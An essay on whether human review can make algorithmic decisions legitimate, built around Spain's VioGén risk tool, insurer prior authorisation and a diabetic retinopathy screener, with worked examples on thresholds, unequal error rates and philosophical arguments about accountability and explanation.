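# Can Human Review Justify Algorithmic Decisions?

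## What it means to defend a decision by pointing to human review

Courts, police forces, hospitals, insurers, universities and employers use predictive models to help make decisions about people. A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that uses facts about a person to produce a score, class, ranking or match. When someone objects to the result, the institution often replies that a person reviewed it. The chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, a large American insurer, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives much the same reason for not classifying several enforcement tools as high-impact AI. Human review,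 in the broad sense that covers both replies, is any step at which a person examines a model's output, or a decision based on it, and has formal power to change it.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a case that illustrates the defence and its difficulties. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours. VioGén, the questionnaire-based model that Spain's Interior Ministry has run since 2007 to estimate whether an abuser will attack again, rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.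 Both the police and the judge could have departed from the score.

### Prediction, decision and justification

VioGén predicted how likely another attack was. The judge decided to leave Escarraman without an order and justified that decision by citing the score and the clean record. The prediction, the decision and the justification can each fail separately.

A prediction can be statistically sound and still be a poor reason for a refusal. According to ministry figures reported in The Star, about 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk have reported further harm, as have 14% of those rated at low risk. "Negligible" therefore meant roughly a one-in-twelve chance. A judge who read only the label might well refuse where a judge who read the frequency would not. A frequency also doesn't identify individuals, so somebody still has to decide how to treat everyone in the group. Route Fifty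 (2025), writing about the risk tool that Louisiana uses for parole, reports experts' point that such a model can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend but can't pinpoint which 40.

Somebody also has to choose the target, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. Institutions often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a stand-in they have records of, such as arrests in place of crimes. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) discuss a well-known American model meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its developers had it predict healthcare costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill patients of other races, so the model understated their need. A nurse who checked its scores one by one against later bills could have found them accurate. The chapter also raises the possibility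 that the health system may really have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched the goal but the goal was at fault. Checking individual scores would not reveal a fault in either the target or the goal.

Even a well-chosen target does not show what an intervention would achieve. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) examine this gap across automated decision systems. The judge needed some idea of how much an order would lower Escarraman's risk, and a risk score does not estimate that.

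The threshold is the score at which the institution acts. A false positive is a person the model flags even though the predicted event would not happen. A false negative is a person the model does not flag even though the event would happen. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 women, 100 of whom will be attacked again unless the police step in.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
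| Flagged, attack coming (true positive) | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged, no attack coming (false positive) | 180 | 40 |
| Not flagged, attack coming (false negative) | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged, no attack coming (true negative) | 720 | 860 |
| Correct predictions | 800 | 910 |

The high threshold is more accurate, but it misses 30 more women. To identify those 30, the police must accept 140 more false positives. That is worthwhile only if one missed attack is worse than about 4.7 needless interventions (140 divided by 30). More generally, let M be the harm from a missed attack and F the harm from a needless intervention, and assume that intervening works. Acting is then better when the probability of an attack exceeds F / (F + M). Refusing an order to a woman with an 8% chance of further harm therefore makes sense only if a missed attack is less than 11.5 times as bad as an unneeded order. A court might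 try to defend that ratio, but it could not derive it from crime statistics. Staffing may determine the choice instead. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that his force could not protect every victim.

The person affected needs reasons that apply to her case. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that being able to understand why an algorithm's decision is correct matters more than being able to inspect how the algorithm works. Escarraman could not have learned from a list of VioGén's question weights why a woman with a black eye, whose husband had choked her, did not need a restraining order. Answerability is a decision-maker's duty to give such reasons to the decision-subject (the person the decision is about) and to face consequences if the reasons are inadequate.

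### Who reviews, when, and with what information

A reviewer can correct only the errors that reach them, so a good deal depends on where in the process the person sits.

In the most familiar arrangement, an official approves each case before the decision takes effect, with access to the model's output and usually other material. Under VioGén, that official is a police officer, who interviews the woman, consults documents and witnesses, fills in the questionnaire and then sees the risk level, which the officer may override. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, and officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit of the system, concludes that the police are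 leaving the decision to an algorithm.

The 95% figure does not prove that conclusion by itself, since careful officers would also agree most of the time with a model that was usually right. If the officers were at fault, the problem could be automation bias or rubber-stamping. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. An officer with this bias hears about the choking and still trusts the "negligible" rating. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without checking them closely enough to find an error, whether or not the officer trusts the machine. A Spanish police union says that in some places one officer has more than 100 victims to look after. An officer with that caseload may sign because there is no time to check.

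Human reviewers do not always defer to the tool, either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with the tool, they said it relied too heavily on historical data and had no information about the context, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match it.

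Reading every case is expensive, and many institutions have staff review only the cases that a model flags. A specialist reviews these before the decision takes effect, using whatever information the file contains. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a firm that manages billing for healthcare providers, told TechTarget that insurers' software approves simple requests by itself and sends the rest to clinicians, who do not see a random sample of the approvals. In her view, the insurers' claim that AI never denies care is technically true, but the software determines which requests could be denied. Her clients are the providers who submit those requests, so she has an interest in the dispute, but her point about sampling does not depend on it. Clinicians in this arrangement can correct a wrong flag, but nobody will see a case that the model should have flagged and did not. That error costs an insurer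 money, but at a child protection agency that screens reports this way, it may mean that no caseworker visits a child at risk.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the person affected has to start it. A manager, panel or court then reviews the decision, ideally with facts that the model had no field for. Barocas and colleagues describe an assessor for a state care programme who recorded that a person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. Anyone hearing an appeal could easily correct that error.

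But people can appeal only against what they know about, and Eticas found that just 35% of women knew their VioGén score. Nobody seems to have appealed against the refusal in Escarraman's case. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) analyses a 2020 ruling by Spain's National Court on a case that matches hers in date, place and outcome. The woman in that case had a duty lawyer at the hearing, and the refusal became final without a challenge.

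The record may also limit what an appeal can find. In the United States, examiners of disability claims must use software that takes them through fixed screens and generates the agency's official explanation, which judges later review. Talbert (2026) points out in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that reasoning the screens leave out never enters the record, so a court has no cue to ask about it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises a more basic worry, that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. If so, appeals must be justified partly on grounds other than accuracy.

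Institutional audit examines the system as a whole. Auditors, who may be staff or outsiders, periodically review records of many scores and what followed them. They can find a pattern, such as the 8% above, that no officer could see from one interview. The system's scale makes audits worthwhile, since Spanish police have carried out more than 8 million VioGén assessments, according to El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026). From 2018, Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it, so in 2021 Eticas began reverse-engineering the system from outside.

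The ministry does revise VioGén itself. The version in use since January 2025 no longer has the lowest risk level, which Escarraman received, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). The government is also preparing more risk factors after a study of dozens of murders and attempted murders, according to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026). These changes may protect women in future cases, but they come too late for anyone a court has already turned away.

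Audits also depend on institutions admitting what they use. In 2025, California's agencies reported no high-risk automated systems. A year later, after the state's technology department questioned them more closely, the count was six, including one that had been scoring prisoners for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

### Justified, lawful, and perceived as fair

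A decision is legitimate when its moral standing gives people reason to accept it even if it turns out to be mistaken. Proceduralism is the view that an appropriate procedure can supply that standing. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) use "legitimacy" more narrowly, to mean the entitlement to hold power over others. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who exercises power, how they exercise it and for what ends. Human review bears mainly on how power is exercised. If an agency is not entitled to score people, having an employee check the scores does not change that. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that decisions that optimise predictive accuracy should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

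In the ruling that Magro Servet analyses, the National Court held the state liable even though it accepted that the police score did not bind the judge and that the officers had formally complied with the rules. It reasoned that the police owe victims of domestic violence more than formal compliance. The judge had the final say, but the court did not examine the judge's refusal, because Spanish law sends claims of judicial error through a separate procedure.

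Laws also differ in what a reviewer's presence changes. US federal policy treats an AI system as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These systems require safeguards, including an opportunity to appeal, unless an agency's AI chief waives them. DHS argues that the safeguards do not apply because its staff do not fully rely on the outputs. Under that argument, a person can lose the opportunity to appeal because an official glanced at the output before the decision. Froude calls the argument a fallacy because nobody can unsee an output. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how Wildeman's caseworkers behaved. It fits better where staff have little other information, as with the border towers whose automated alerts determine where agents go. California's law, by contrast, covers systems that "assist or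 replace" human discretion, so a human signature does not exempt a system. The same tool could meet one definition but not the other, even if it treated people in the same way.

Perceived fairness matters in practice because, as *Fair governance with humans and machines* notes, people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to comply with the law. But perceptions can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Enron and Volkswagen, which both seemed to be upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. A woman who hears that a judge considered her request may feel fairly treated, but she may feel differently if she learns that the judge relied on a score.

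The question is when human review of a decision gives the person affected good reason to accept it. Eight cases serve as tests: judges who see risk scores in bail and sentencing, police who check facial recognition matches, radiologists who read mammograms with AI, insurance doctors who approve denials of nursing care, admissions officers who see a predicted score, university panels that judge students flagged by AI-writing detectors, recruiters who choose from an AI-ranked list, and Uber drivers who challenged their dismissals.

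## Whether a good procedure can justify a mistaken decision

The philosopher David Estlund uses juries to argue that a decision can bind people even when it is mistaken, as Monaghan (2022) recounts in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*. A jury can convict an innocent person even if the trial was fair, the defence lawyer was competent and the jurors weighed the evidence honestly. Estlund calls the errors of a generally reliable procedure "honest mistakes". A prison officer who privately believes the prisoner is innocent should still not unlock the cell. If a verdict stopped being binding whenever the jury was wrong, police and jailers would have to act on their own opinion of each defendant's guilt.

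Proceduralism holds that a decision's legitimacy comes from the procedure that produced it, whereas a correctness theory makes legitimacy depend on whether the decision is right. Under a correctness theory, refusing Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order was illegitimate simply because she needed one. A proceduralist has to ask whether the police interview, the risk score and the court hearing together formed a procedure good enough to give her reason to accept even a mistaken refusal.

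Monaghan states the general idea as a transmission thesis, on which a procedure P with properties Q passes a normative property N to its outputs O. Here N is legitimacy, and O might be a verdict, a bail decision or a hospital referral. Nobody thinks a bribed judge passes legitimacy to a ruling, so Q must contain something, but philosophers disagree about what. An institution that defends a decision by saying a person reviewed it in effect claims that human review belongs in Q.

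Some candidates for Q have instrumental value, meaning they tend to produce good results, as an accurate test does. Others have non-instrumental value and matter whatever the results. Some people put explanations in the second group, along with a rule that everyone must face the same threshold.

### How reliable the procedure must be

Estlund requires only that a political procedure do better than chance. Monaghan thinks this standard is far too low. He imagines a court that decides guilt by flipping a weighted coin that gives the right verdict 50.01% of the time. The court does better than chance, but hardly anyone would think that a prisoner had to accept its verdicts. The coin gives those verdicts almost no legitimacy if legitimacy comes in degrees, and none at all if legitimacy requires a minimum level of reliability.

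Monaghan also distinguishes being reliable from being the best option available. People should sometimes go along with an unreliable procedure because every alternative has worse consequences, but that doesn't make the procedure's outputs legitimate. The same applies to human review. If a risk tool is right 55% of the time and a reviewer raises that to 60%, the institution should probably keep the reviewer, but that improvement alone doesn't give people a reason to accept the 40% of decisions that are still wrong.

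His next condition concerns predictable failure. A Mercator world map correctly shows that Germany is larger than Belgium, but it also makes Greenland look about as large as Africa because it enlarges land far from the equator. The map justifies a belief about Germany and Belgium but not one about Greenland and Africa, however reliable it is on average. Monaghan thinks legal procedures work the same way and points out that courts overturn convictions when defendants show that an incompetent lawyer caused the result.

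Every imperfect procedure predictably makes some mistakes, so "predictable" needs a narrower meaning here. Spain's Interior Ministry knows that some of the women VioGén rates at negligible risk will come to further harm. If that knowledge were enough to make a decision illegitimate, no fallible procedure could pass its legitimacy on to its decisions. The map example suggests that mistakes are predictable in the relevant sense when people can pick out the bad cases in advance from some feature of the situation, such as distance from the equator. Human review can fail in this way. A police force that overloads its officers can foresee that they will sign some scores without checking them, and a mistake that results would be hard to call honest.

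### Whether accuracy is enough

IDx-DR, one of the first medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed on the market, illustrates the dispute about Q. It screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a condition that can cause blindness. A practitioner with no expertise in reading retinal images photographs the patient's retinas and uploads the pictures. Within minutes, the device calculates a score, compares it with a threshold, and recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

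On the accuracy-only view, a referral is legitimate if it comes from the most accurate procedure available. Patients have a reason to agree, since none of them knows in advance who will get a wrong result. The view draws on Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), who argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that it is often best to treat people with similar risks similarly, based on the most accurate estimates available, which in practice means using one threshold for everybody. But they write about social welfare rather than legitimacy, and they say the strategy does not suit every setting, so the accuracy-only view claims more than they do.

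A single threshold often produces unequal error rates, and an invented example shows why. A clinic has 200 patients from each of two groups and 120 specialist appointments. The device scores every patient either 60% or 10%. The scores are calibrated, meaning they match the real frequencies. In both groups, 60% of patients who score 60% have the disease, as do 10% of those who score 10%. The clinic refers everyone who scores 60%.

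| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 60% | 100 | 20 |
| Patients who score 10% | 100 | 180 |
| Patients with the disease | 70 | 30 |
| Patients with the disease whom the clinic misses | 10 | 18 |
| Share of patients with the disease whom the clinic misses | 14% | 60% |

A sick patient in group B is about four times as likely to go without a referral as one in group A, although a given score means the same thing in both groups. If the clinic tries to narrow the gap by moving 20 appointments from high-scoring patients in group A to low-scoring patients in group B, it can expect to find 2 more cases in group B and miss 12 more in group A. Group B's miss rate would fall only to 53%. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that attempts to equalise error rates can do this kind of harm, and can even harm members of every group.

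*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) adds that, under certain assumptions, the single threshold is also the best rule within each group. This fits the formula F / (F + M), in which the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and not on who the patient is. The result holds only if the scores are close to the true probabilities and each kind of error is equally bad in both groups.

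A calibrated score can still leave out relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated and still lead it to refuse creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. Similarly, among the 180 low-scoring patients in group B, better images might separate the 18 who are sick from the 162 who are not, which would make the device both more accurate and less unequal. Someone who cares only about accuracy can therefore object to errors that come from careless measurement, so the disagreement is about the errors that remain after the institution has done its best.

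### When the errors fall on one group

Monaghan holds that even a very accurate procedure can lack legitimacy if its errors fall mainly on one group. If a court is right 90% of the time but a minority suffers nearly all the mistakes, members of that minority can fairly ask why they should obey a procedure that does not work for them.

The hypothetical results for IDx-DR in the table show what this objection requires. In each row, the device screens 80 patients from a majority group and 20 from a minority group, and it classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. Every error is a false negative, in which a patient with retinopathy goes home without a referral.

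| Distribution of the 10 errors | Majority correct | Minority correct | Majority error rate | Minority error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the minority | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0% | 50% |
| All on the majority | 70 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Five on each group | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 6.25% | 25% |
| In proportion to group size | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 10% | 10% |

These rows are equivalent on the accuracy-only view. When all the errors fall on the minority, its members' results are no more accurate than a coin flip. When each group has five errors, a minority patient is still four times as likely to get a wrong result, because five errors among 20 people is one in four and five among 80 is one in 16.

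Errors in proportion to group size can still burden the groups unequally, because the device can miss only patients who have the disease. Suppose 4 of the minority patients and 40 of the majority patients have retinopathy. If errors are in proportion to group size, the device misses 2 of the 4 and 8 of the 40, which is half of the sick minority patients but only a fifth of the sick majority patients. The fairness criterion called equality of opportunity compares these rates. Monaghan asks that failures be "relatively uniformly distributed", but he would have to say whether he means the rate among all patients in each group or only among those with the disease.

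His condition also seems too strong in one respect. When all the errors fall on the majority, the device is still right for 87.5% of its members. They seem to have little reason to reject it merely because it works even better for the minority. An uneven distribution of errors seems more serious when the procedure is unreliable for one group, or when the errors add to a group's other disadvantages. Monaghan gives a reason to care about added disadvantages. In many US states, people with felony convictions lose the vote, so a group that suffers most of the wrongful convictions also loses influence over the laws that led to them.

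A defender of the accuracy-only view might reply that there are two procedures, a reliable one for the majority and an unreliable one for the minority, so reliability is still all that matters. Monaghan answers that this division has no natural stopping point. It can continue until each decision has its own procedure, which is either always right or always wrong, and the view is then a correctness theory again. This answer counts against unlimited division, but it does not show that checking reliability separately for a few large groups is a mistake.

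### What this means for human review

One account of legitimacy, developed for devices like IDx-DR, includes only accuracy and a fair distribution of errors in Q. It does not require explanations or a single threshold, on the grounds that a referral system distributes scarce appointments across a whole population. Suppose Paul and Paula have the same score but belong to different groups, and the clinic refers only Paula because it uses separate thresholds to even out errors between the groups. If Paul complains, the clinic can tell him that the decision is not really about him.

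That answer is only partly convincing. It explains why the clinic cannot give everyone an appointment, but Paul is the one who may lose his sight, and he may be owed reasons whether or not they improve the results. The account is also narrow, because it assumes that the practitioner simply follows the device's output and leaves open what legitimacy requires in other cases, such as when a doctor and a patient choose a treatment together.

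If only results count, a reviewer adds to a decision's legitimacy only by reducing errors or spreading them more fairly. A practitioner who cannot read retinal images and overrides IDx-DR on a hunch would probably make referrals less legitimate. Skill in overriding a model may be uncommon even among professionals. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study in which only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it.

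A reviewer can also improve the distribution of errors without improving accuracy. Suppose that IDx-DR makes all 10 of its errors on the minority. A reviewer catches five of them but wrongly sends home five majority patients whom the device would have referred. Decisions are still correct for 90 of 100 patients, so on the accuracy-only view the reviewer has achieved nothing. Monaghan could count the change as an improvement, although the minority's error rate is still 25%. An institution has to measure whether a particular review procedure has either effect.

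Narayanan also argues that people should be involved because no policy anticipates every case. He describes a Facebook moderator who found a photograph with a dehumanising caption about a Black child. Her manager would not take the post down, apparently because the written rules did not cover an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. The moderator had examined the post and understood it, but she had no discretion to act on her judgement.

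### Uses that review may not rescue

Wang and colleagues doubt that systems they call predictive optimization can meet even instrumental standards. In these systems, machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual, and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Admitting college applicants by their predicted first-year grades is one example. The definition excludes fixed test-score requirements and software that imitates admissions officers' past choices. IDx-DR also seems to fall outside it, because it looks for a disease the patient already has. So do facial recognition and AI-writing detection, which concern who someone is or what they have already done.

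They illustrate the problem with a fictional state that drops its age limit for driving and instead requires applicants to pass a risk evaluation as well as a driving test. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But its data include nobody under 16, and because accidents are rare, the developers train the model on speeding violations instead. The safety gains turn out much smaller than expected. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can appeal, but they do not know what they would have to rebut.

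Suppose the state now has an examiner review every refusal. The examiner could help a teenager whose address was wrong in the records. But the examiner could not supply the missing data on younger drivers, and might be no better than the model at predicting which 15-year-old will crash.

Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages. They examined eight of these against seven objections and found at least some evidence for every objection in every case. One objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Another is that models often do worse in use than in development. For example, Epic, a large American health technology company, claimed that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who do not. Guessing would score 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals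 had adopted the model, a 2021 study found a score of 0.63.

The eight cases do not establish that every such system fails. Wang and colleagues chose them for their importance and the available documentation, and some of the evidence is indirect. For a life insurance tool, all seven objections rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. The abstract of the 2024 journal version replaces the 2023 draft's presumption of illegitimacy with the claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms. Both versions put the burden of proof on developers, which is easier to defend than a ban. In the draft, Wang and colleagues call for stronger justification when the consequences are severe, the person has little choice, or the decision imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity.

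Wang and colleagues accept that human involvement can matter. They say that their criticisms apply less strongly the further a system departs from their definition, such as when an official treats a score as one factor among several. But an appeal that could correct the model requires an explanation, access to the data and staff with time to investigate, all of which reduce the savings that made the model attractive. Narayanan, a co-author, describes vendors that sell tools by promising full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

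Wang and colleagues' argument also depends on how the model compares with the alternatives. If accidents and crimes are hard to predict with or without machine learning, replacing the model with an official's intuition may not help. They suggest fixed rules, or a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery might be sensible for college places, but they accept that it may not suit bail decisions.

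### Who is entitled to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt object that all these tests leave out entitlement. Suppose you invest wisely and your friend wastes money. You would make better decisions about your friend's finances, but that does not entitle you to make them. Similarly, having an accurate and fair model does not by itself entitle a company to influence who goes to jail. They criticise Wang and colleagues for concentrating on accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but acknowledge that the group treats these as necessary but not sufficient.

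They then consider three philosophical theories of state legitimacy and find that each applies badly or incompletely to automated systems. One theory relies on consent, which must be informed and voluntary. Many people do not know that a model is assessing them, and a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use a risk tool. Poorer people tend to have fewer alternatives, so a consent standard would expose them to more illegitimate systems.

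Public reason, a theory associated with John Rawls, requires institutions to justify power with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for constitutional basics, such as equal political rights. It helps little with questions like how many people a court should detain unnecessarily to prevent one crime, because reasonable people disagree on them.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which rests on citizens having equal influence over collective decisions. Voters would not have to settle technical questions. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance and under what constraints, and leave insurers to calculate the premiums. Wealth and education make citizens' influence unequal in practice, so Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic procedures confer legitimacy as a matter of degree.

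The example of the friend is persuasive partly because people already have a right to manage their own money. Nobody has a right to set their own bail or to take the next specialist appointment. Some institution has to make those decisions, and citizens choosing that institution have good reason to care how accurate it is. Accuracy can therefore be one reason to authorise a decision-maker, even if it cannot replace the authorisation.

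Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that an existing power usually covers new ways of exercising it. An employer that may lawfully hire people does not need new permission for each method of choosing them. New permission is needed when a system brings in a new decision-maker or substantially changes the power. They mention COMPAS, an American risk tool that gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention. What counts as a substantial change is debatable, since a paper checklist written by consultants would also give outsiders some influence over a judge.

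Their argument suggests a role for human review that does not depend on better results. The law authorises a judge, not the company that built the risk tool, to decide on detention. A judge who weighs the case and could reasonably reach a different conclusion is still making that decision, even if the judge is no more accurate than the tool. If the judge signs whatever the score recommends, much of the power has passed to whoever chose the tool's target and threshold. A judge who can depart from individual scores but has no say over the target or threshold keeps only part of the authority the law assigned.

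## What a human decision-maker may owe the person affected

Paul, the patient the eye clinic did not refer, could accept that the clinic had the authority to decide and that its device was accurate, and still object to how the clinic treated him. He might say that nobody looked at his case, that nobody gave him a reason, or that he has nobody to complain to. He might think that a machine should not settle whether someone keeps their sight, or want to know who will take the blame if he loses his. Each complaint rests on a different argument that human involvement has value apart from its results, so a reviewer who resolves one complaint may not resolve the others.

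### Looking at the individual case

The argument for individual judgement is short:

1. People deserve an assessment of their own case on its merits.
2. A model can assess a person only by generalising from other people's cases.
3. Therefore a human being should make the assessment.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) calls the ideal behind this argument individualised justice. Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that only human judgement can meaningfully serve that ideal.

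This ideal is easy to confuse with accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. But if the developers added a question about transfusions, the doctor would have nothing to correct. Someone who values individual judgement for its own sake would say that the patient still has a complaint, because the software has only moved her into a smaller group.

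Human beings generalise too, so if generalising wrongs people, doctors and judges wrong them all the time. A doctor knows how refusing a blood transfusion affects an operation because of what happened to other patients. A judge who gives weight to remorse relies on a belief about remorseful defendants.

A defender can reply that a doctor does not have to decide in advance which facts will matter. Developers usually fix a model's inputs before the patient arrives, but a doctor may realise halfway through a conversation that something nobody asked about is decisive. This claim is more modest than Binns's, and it is weaker against a language model that can read a patient's whole letter than against a formula with 20 fields. Even then, somebody has to decide which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that in a society with structural injustice, algorithms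 left to themselves lack a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar. For instance, two job applicants may have the same gap in their employment records, but one may have it because employers discriminated against her.

Individual judgement also conflicts with consistency. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications a month and has staff to review 100 of them closely. If applicants have to ask for a close review, people with lawyers and free time will probably get most of the reviews. Binns identifies this as a problem of justice in its own right, since applying human judgement unevenly also distributes individual justice unevenly. Publishing a rule for choosing the 100, or choosing them at random, would help, but the other 900 applicants would still have only the model's assessment.

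This argument supports a review procedure only if the reviewer has information that the model did not use, ideally from the person concerned. The reviewer also needs time to consider it and the freedom to act on a feature that no rule mentions. The Facebook moderator who could not remove a dehumanising post understood the problem but lacked that freedom. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable facts, and that humans often review algorithmic output badly. A reviewer who sees just the score has only part of the quantifiable information that the model used.

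### Giving reasons

The Explainability Thesis is the claim that institutions should not base important decisions about people on outputs that nobody can explain. The argument for it has two premises: decision-makers owe people reasons for important decisions about them, and someone who relies on a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, has no reasons to give.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that the demand for justification varies with the stakes and is strictest in settings such as courts. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) treats the duty to make algorithms explicable as prima facie, meaning that other duties can outweigh it. Cheon thinks explicability gives the people affected good grounds for trust and strengthens the decision-makers' own autonomy. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, other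 writers appeal to people's ability to argue their own case.

Developers have tried to supply the missing reasons with a second program that explains the first. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe two well-known methods and find both disappointing. One, LIME, takes a single decision and builds a simple linear model that gives the same result for that person. Suppose a lender refuses Steve, who earns $30,000 and is 30 points short of the score he needs. Near his income, each extra $1,000 adds 3 points, so the linear model implies that he needs another $10,000. But if the real model's curve levels off above $35,000, Steve could earn that much more and still fall short. Stacey, who earns $60,000, would get a different explanation from the same lender, because each linear model closely matches the curve only near the applicant's own income.

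The other method, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs the way game theorists divide a shared bill. If Alice books a taxi first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaging over both orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP calculates similar shares for inputs such as income and debt. Babic and colleagues object that both methods rationalise a prediction afterwards and do not reveal how the model produced it.

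Critics of the Explainability Thesis reply that human minds are opaque too. *Deep opacity and AI* notes the charge that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that they do not apply to each other. Babic and colleagues compare the situation to an American appeals court, which generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact. It asks whether the trial judge made a legal error and gave sound reasons, without trying to discover what really moved her. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, points out that patients routinely follow medical advice that they could not check without years of training. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands why it is dangerous.

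Ferreira concedes that people can in principle discuss their reasoning, while an inscrutable algorithm cannot. The charge of a double standard therefore seems to give decision-makers an excuse for not revealing the causes of every decision, but not for withholding reasons altogether. A trial judge may not know what caused her decision, but she still has to commit to reasons that another court can reject.

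Babic and colleagues propose asking for a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has an infection. His wish explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

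Suppose an algorithm places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. To judge whether the ranking was right, he would have to know how his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely survival compare with other patients'. A list of the inputs that lowered his rank would not be enough. A rule can also be transparent but indefensible, for example if an otherwise fair queue penalises anyone who drives a red sports car.

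This seems right about what Tom most needs, but a justification written afterwards can hide how the institution really decides. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court would care whether a trial judge had taken a bribe, however good her stated reasons were. They also imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and later switches to the poorest first. Every patient could receive a respectable reason, and only someone who compared the reasons would notice the switch.

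The argument from reasons therefore supports human review only if the reviewer has enough evidence to judge whether the decision is correct, tells the person why it was made, and uses reasons that also hold for similar cases. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who does not understand the basis for a recommendation may only rationalise it. One check is whether the reviewer could have written an equally convincing letter for the opposite decision. Institutions may be tempted to skip such checks because a human presence alone can reassure people. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them.

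### Answering for the decision

Being given a reason does Paul little good if a bad reason has no consequences. Answerability is meant to ensure that it does. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, calls this accountability and gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The bank would have to explain how its scoring system works and why the system suits the purpose. If the customer rejected that explanation, the bank might have to ask an employee to reconsider the application, or face a penalty. The argument for human involvement is that anyone with power over others should be accountable in this way. Because software cannot take on an obligation or suffer a penalty, a person or an organisation has to be accountable for its decisions.

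The decision-maker and the person affected may disagree about what counts as an adequate justification. Binns mentions online lenders that consider how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. A lender may think a correlation with repayment is justification enough, while an applicant may think capital letters have nothing to do with debt. Accountability becomes a formality if the lender's standards always prevail, but letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow anyone to veto even the most accurate and careful system.

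Binns's answer is public reason, which limits the lender to reasons that no reasonable person would reject. As Stone and Mittelstadt object, this standard leaves many disputes open, but it can still exclude some justifications. It would rule out an appeal to divine guidance, even if it would not settle the dispute about capital letters.

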